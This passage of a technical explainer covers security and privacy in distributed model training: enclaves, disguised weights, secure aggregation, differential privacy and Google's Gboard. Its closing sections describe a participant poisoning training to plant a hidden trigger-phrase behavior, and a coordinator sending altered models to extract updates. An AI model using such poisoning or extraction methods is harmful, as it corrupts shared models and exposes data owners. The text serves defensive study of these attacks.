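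Encrypted numbers also take up more space. In the scheme that Hosseini and colleagues use, typical settings turn a 16-bit number into at least 70 bits, so a 200-gigabyte update would grow to at least 875 gigabytes. Like ML-KEM, these schemes rely on structured lattices for their security, so a break of elliptic-curve cryptography wouldn't affect them.

### Adding and training inside sealed hardware

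An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's operator can't normally read it. The chip can sign a statement of which program the enclave is running. Each site checks that statement, then encrypts its update for the enclave. The enclave decrypts the updates, adds them up and sends back an encrypted sum.

On the link, this looks the same as ordinary encryption, but the operator of the coordinator can't read the updates.

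Enclaves have often had little memory, so Meta's federated learning system, Papaya, gives its enclave as little work as possible. As Huba and colleagues described it in 2022, each phone sends its masked update to an ordinary server and sends the enclave only the short seed of the mask, encrypted. Once enough phones have contributed, the enclave regenerates their masks, adds them up and sends the total to the server, which subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates. Phones can send updates whenever they are ready, which pairwise masks don't allow. But the server still gets the sum of the updates, so the weights are no safer than with ordinary secure aggregation.

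To protect the weights from the operator as well, the training has to run inside enclaves. Nvidia's data center chips have offered this since the H100. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues measured how much this slows training. With four protected chips, a training step took 8 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, because the chips had to encrypt and check every piece of the all-reduce. Nvidia says its newer chips encrypt the connections between them at nearly full speed, which should remove much of this slowdown.

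Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with an attack called TEE.fail, using a device attached to the memory connection that cost less than $1,000 to build. The owner of a rented building could do this, unlike an eavesdropper on a distant cable.

### Disguised weights

A server can hide a model with less computation by changing its weights in ways that cancel out when the model runs. Suppose a signal enters an artificial neuron through a weight of 3 and leaves through a weight of 4, so the two weights multiply it by 12. If the server doubles the first weight and halves the second, they become 6 and 2, which still multiply the signal by 12. This works with the common ReLU neuron, which passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones.

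Yang and colleagues build on a method that disguises a whole network this way, with fresh random factors in every round. The server also adds a random offset to the weights in the last layer. Clients train on the disguised model and return gradients. The server can then use the random numbers it generated to recover the true gradients.

An eavesdropper sees only disguised weights, but in the basic version of the method these still reveal a great deal. The factors cancel out, so only the offsets make the model's answers wrong, and each output has only one unknown offset. If the model sorts pictures into ten categories, an eavesdropper with some labeled pictures could probably find all ten offsets and obtain a working model.

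Pluralis Research, a company that organizes training over the internet, disguises weights for a different reason. It wants strangers to contribute computing power in return for a share of what the finished model earns, which won't work if any of them can copy the whole model. Each contributor therefore gets only one stage of the model, a block of consecutive layers. But an attacker could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

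*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) makes stages copied at different times incompatible. Suppose the last weight of one stage is 6 and the first weight of the next is 5, with a product of 30. At the first change, the first stage multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5. At the second change, they do the same with 10, which gives 120 and 0.25. Both pairs still multiply to 30, but an attacker who copied the 12 before the second change and the 0.25 after it gets a product of 3. The real method uses random rotations of thousands of numbers at once, and neighboring stages discard each rotation after applying it.

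If an attacker controls a share p of the machines, and the run has S stages with R copies of each, the attacker's chance of collecting a compatible set within T changes is about

(T − 2)·(3pR)^S

as long as 3pR is small. Take an attacker with 0.1 percent of the machines and a model with ten stages and ten copies of each. Without the rotations, the attacker would almost certainly have every stage after a thousand periods. With them, the chance is about 6 in 10 billion even after a million. The protection weakens quickly as the run grows, however. With 100 copies of each stage and the same share of the machines, the fuller version of the formula gives the attacker a 75 percent chance, unless the system also prevents participants from moving between stages.

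The rotations had little effect on final loss or training time. Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens, on a single machine that simulated the network. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion weights, and its final loss was 3.17 with rotations and 3.16 without. Training took 1.6 percent longer with rotations.

They also tested what an attacker could do with mismatched stages. A one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 assembled from such stages initially performed no better than a model with random weights. Training it to a fixed level of quality took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch.

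If the same text passes through the model at both times, an attacker can use a faster attack, comparing the signals between the stages to solve for the missing rotation. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent. But the attacker may not need identical text. A rotation also turns the directions in which the signals vary most, so an attacker with enough recordings could try to match those directions.

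None of this protects against someone who reads the traffic between stages. One stage generates each rotation and sends it to the next, so an eavesdropper could collect all the rotations and undo them. Long and colleagues assume secure connections between the machines, as the designers of secure aggregation do.

*Agora* describes Pluralis-8B, a much larger model that Pluralis also trained in stages, with 8.6 billion weights. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines trained it on 500 billion tokens, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. The lost efficiency comes from training over the internet, not from hiding anything. The run used AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, so rotating the weights would change the course of training. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different optimizer, Muon.

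The links in this run carried weights as well as the signals between layers. Every 20 steps, each machine sent 5 percent of its stage's weights to computers that Pluralis runs, which averaged them with the other copies. A contributor's entire stage therefore crossed its link every 400 steps. These computers handled weights from every stage, so the design hides the full model from contributors but not from Pluralis.

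A company with several data centers could use this layout to put different stages at different sites. An intruder at one site would then get only part of the model. But the sites would have to exchange signals for every batch of text, and the company would still need to encrypt the links.

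## Sites whose owners do not trust one another

Secure aggregation and differential privacy are far more useful when the sites belong to different owners. Hospitals that train a model together may still distrust the coordinator and one another even if they encrypt their links.

The owners usually can't hide the model from one another, because in ordinary data-parallel training every participant holds the full weights and can keep a copy. To prevent copying, they need a contract or a design like Pluralis Research's, which gives each participant only part of the model. Masks and noise can protect only the training records and whatever else an update reveals about its owner's data.

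### Current runs with several owners

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. After every 100 training steps, as in DiLoCo, each site sent its weight change of about 1.4 gigabytes to a coordinator on a virtual machine. The finished model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place.

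The researchers describe neither masks nor privacy noise, and had little reason to use either. All three sites held the same public collection of web text, and the coordinator assigned each site the blocks to train on, so it could match every update to the text behind it.

Masks would also have suited this run badly. Supercomputers start jobs from a queue and stop them after a fixed time, so sites joined and left during the run. The software treated a round with only one site as normal. LUMI and Frontier eventually dropped out and Snellius continued alone, so from then on the sum was just Snellius's update.

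Pluralis-8B, the model that Pluralis trained on strangers' machines over the internet, also learned from public text. The protections that *Agora* describes mainly guard against participants who might disrupt the run. A central service checks each machine's memory and connection, verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software, and gives it a short-lived signed credential. Machines check one another's credentials directly, so an excluded machine can't get around the service. But contributors' weights are not hidden from Pluralis, whose own computers average them.

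Hospitals have patient data to protect. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes an older version of its medical training software, in which hospitals encrypt their updates with keys that the server doesn't have. The server adds up the encrypted updates and returns a total that only the hospitals can read. In a test with a model that finds the spleen in CT scans, encryption increased the size of each message from 19 to 283 megabytes and lengthened training by 16 to 20 percent. But every hospital can decrypt with the same key, so if one hospital gave it to the server, the server could read the updates from all of them.

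### When there are few participants

In the earlier masking example, sites A, B and C had updates of 12, 30 and 25, which add up to 67. If only A and B take part, the sum is 42, and A can subtract its own 12 to get B's update of 30, even though the masks worked as intended.

With three sites, B and C can pool their updates and subtract them from the sum to get A's update, 67 − 30 − 25 = 12. If K sites take part, any K − 1 of them can work out the remaining site's update in the same way. A smaller group can subtract its own updates to get the sum over everyone else. No protocol can prevent this if the participants learn the exact sum. Sending them the new weights instead doesn't help if they know the update rule, because they can work out the sum from the change in the weights.

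Training with two sites is realistic. Palanciyan and colleagues also ran LUMI and Snellius as a pair. Masks would have hidden each site's update from the coordinator, but not from the other site.

Counting participants isn't enough either, because one person may control several. In an open run, an attacker could enter K − 1 machines under different names and wait for a victim to join. A coordinator that decides who may join could do the same with its own machines. A few hospitals can prevent this by checking one another's identities before they start.

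Two parties can avoid revealing the exact sum by using secure multiparty computation, in which they jointly calculate a result while keeping their inputs secret. If the calculation includes privacy noise that neither party knows, neither can recover the other's exact contribution by subtracting its own from the result. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient Secure and Private Multi-Party Deep Learning*, made such two-party training 16 to 182 times as fast as under earlier protocols and reduced its traffic by a factor of 56 to 794.

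### What a larger sum still reveals

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured the leak through the sum as mutual information, the number of bits that seeing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose N participants each compute a gradient on B examples. Under certain assumptions about the gradients, the sum reveals no more about one participant's gradient than

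C·d / ((N − 1)·B) + (d/2)·log(N / (N − 1))

Here d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and C is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. By this formula, a sum over eight sites can reveal 130 to 140 times as much about each site as a sum over a thousand phones. The limit also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Colluding participants can subtract their own updates from the total, so N should count only the honest ones. With one honest participant, N − 1 is zero and the limit becomes infinite, which matches the K − 1 case.

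In experiments with small image-recognition networks, the sum of more than 20 participants' updates revealed less than 5 percent of the information in one participant's batch. Each batch had 32 photos, so even 5 percent is as much information as one and a half whole photos contain. Larger batches reduced the leak.

Exchanging updates less often also reduced leakage. By the time a simple model reached 85 percent accuracy, the sums had revealed 0.11 percent of a participant's data if participants exchanged gradients at every step, and about half as much if they trained locally between exchanges. The same may hold for DiLoCo, though the models tested had fewer than 90,000 weights.

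The formula assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution, which poorly describes a children's hospital and a cancer clinic. It also gives only an average, as *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out, and an average can hide a serious leak. If the name of a rare drug appears in only one hospital's records, the gradients for that word's own input weights are zero at every other hospital, and the sum contains the one hospital's values unchanged, however many hospitals take part.

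In 2024, Ngo, Östman and colleagues tested secure aggregation against an attacker who knows two updates that a participant might have sent and has to tell from the sum which one it was. They found that it gives weak protection even in a single round, because independent updates rarely hide one another when they have many entries. Suppose 1,000 participants each send an update of length 1, and the updates point in random directions in a space with a million dimensions. Along the direction of the update the attacker is looking for, the other 999 add up to only about 0.03, while that update contributes 1. Real updates share some directions, which makes the attack harder, and few attackers would know two complete candidates. Still, the result shows that summing an update with many others does not guarantee that it stays hidden.

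Differential privacy does provide a guarantee for every record, including the one with the rare drug. The guarantee also covers the finished model, which every participant keeps and may later publish. But the hospitals have to agree on the unit they are protecting. Unless they coordinate, a patient with records at two hospitals counts as two units, and that patient's ε doubles.

The more sites that might collude, the more noise each site must add. Colluding sites can subtract the noise they added themselves, so a site that fears all the others must add the full amount itself. In *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), every participant adds noise to its update and then splits the result into random shares for several servers. The servers can reconstruct an individual update only if they all collude, and even then they get the noisy version.

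It is unclear how much differential privacy would reduce a large language model's performance. Luo and colleagues list it as an important next step for training across universities, but warn that noise that is acceptable in a small model can seriously degrade one with a billion weights.

### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has used secure aggregation and differential privacy together on a large scale. Its phones need protection because their training updates can reveal what users type. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used updates to Gboard's next-word model to recover the words users had typed, and could largely reconstruct the sentences. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

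*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models trained with differential privacy, two of which also used secure aggregation. The models are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. At least 6,500 phones contribute to each round, and the server adds noise with a multiplier of 7. The privacy unit is all the data on one phone.

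Google released the US English model with both defenses in June 2023, replacing one that had only differential privacy. The privacy parameter ρ comes from concentrated differential privacy, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The ε values in the table are calculated from ρ with the earlier formula, using a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

| | Earlier US English model | Model with both defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | No | Yes |
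| Rounds of training | 2,800 | 1,360 |
| Most rounds any phone joined | 7 | 2 |
| ρ | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| ε, at most | about 12 | about 5 |

Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, credit this improvement to better pretraining on public text and stricter limits on how often a phone may take part. The masks didn't cause it. They only hid individual phones' updates from the server, and they made training notably slower. Users chose the new model's suggestions almost as often as those of a model trained without privacy noise.

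Four hospitals couldn't copy Google's approach with phones if each wanted to protect its whole dataset, because the noise would be 7 clipping lengths and their four updates can add up to at most 4. The phones' updates can add up to 6,500 clipping lengths in one direction, and Google could choose from about 15 million phones and use each one only once or twice. The hospitals would have to settle for protecting individual patients or records.

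The guarantees vary even with so many phones. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports an ε of 4.84 for a later English model and 11.58 for the Spanish model in Mexico.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system that doesn't need masks. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it for processing in enclaves, the protected hardware described earlier. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Outsiders can read the training program and check that it adds the promised noise.

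Because all the data is available before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions. In a run of 5,000 rounds, it used each phone at most three times, compared with eight under the old system. A new English model had a ρ of 0.215, a third of the production model's, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Users typed just as fast with it.

The system also has to stop its operator from returning it to an earlier state. An operator who reran the same round 100 times could average the 100 results, each with different noise, and reduce the noise by a factor of 10. The key service therefore records the latest released result. When the program restarts, the enclave running it checks that record and does not resume from an earlier point.

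Hospitals could pool their records in the same way if the law allows it and they trust the chip makers. But Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need enclaves with GPUs.

### A coordinator that cheats

The coordinator passes on the sites' public keys during setup, so it could replace them with its own and pose to each site as all the others. Sites can prevent this by signing their keys, which is easy for a few owners who know one another.

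The coordinator also distributes the model, which gives it a way around the masks. In 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed that the coordinator can send the real model to one participant and altered models to the others, so that the others' updates are all zeros. The masks still cancel and the coordinator still learns only the sum, but the sum is now that one participant's update.

The remedy is to make sure that every site has the same model. The sites can compare a short fingerprint of the weights before they upload anything. They can also include the fingerprint in the calculation that generates their masks, so that if two sites have different models, their masks won't cancel and the coordinator gets a total that looks random. Either check adds almost no overhead compared with sending an update.

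A coordinator could still send every site the same harmful model, designed to make the sum of their updates reveal more than usual. Comparing fingerprints would not detect this, because they would all match. The sites can compute each new model themselves from the aggregates and reject any that differs, although the coordinator might also lie about the aggregates. Noise that each site adds before uploading is more dependable. Zhang and colleagues note that it adds protection even against a malicious server.

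### Masks also hide sabotage

A participant may want to damage the model or teach it a hidden behavior. Suppose five sites send 2, 3, 1, 2 and 92 for one weight, and the last is sabotage. A coordinator that sees the separate numbers can reject the 92, or use the median, which is 2. If the sites mask their numbers, the coordinator sees only the total, 100, and computes an average of 20.

Clipping doesn't solve this by itself, because each site clips its own update and the masks hide whether it did. Several research groups have proposed ways for a site to prove that its hidden update is acceptable. In RoFL, which Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues published in 2023, each site uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its masked update stays within a size limit, without revealing anything else about the update. With a limit of 5 in the example, the saboteur could raise the average only to 2.6.

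These proofs require a lot of computation for large models. If a proof needs even one elliptic-curve multiplication per weight, at roughly 50 microseconds each, then 100 billion weights would take one processor core about two months. The sites could split the work among thousands of cores, but they would have to repeat it at every exchange. A size limit also doesn't stop a saboteur from sending small harmful updates in every round.

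Other designs filter out updates that differ from the rest. In a 2020 design by So, Güler and Avestimehr, participants use secret shares to compute the distances between their updates. The coordinator sees only the distances and keeps the updates that are close together. This works best when honest participants have similar data. With only a few hospitals, the coordinator may discard an honest update because it comes from the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

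The coordinator could also divide the sites into groups, get a masked sum from each, and compare the sums. That is reasonable with thousands of phones, but with eight sites in groups of two, each site can read its partner's update, just as when only two sites take part.

Enclaves make it possible to check the software instead of the update. Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL, in which each participant trains inside an enclave and the coordinator verifies the code before accepting the result. *Agora*'s check for unmodified software has a similar purpose. Neither prevents a participant from running unmodified software on poisoned data.

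Since all the sites hold the weights, they can also test the model after each exchange and undo an update that makes it worse. This catches crude sabotage, but not a behavior that appears only in response to a secret phrase. It also doesn't show which site sent the bad update. Repeating the sum without one site at a time would show this, but the differences between the totals would also expose each site's update.

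Luo and colleagues call it an open question whether even medians and similar rules, which work on visible updates, keep their guarantees at the scale of language models.
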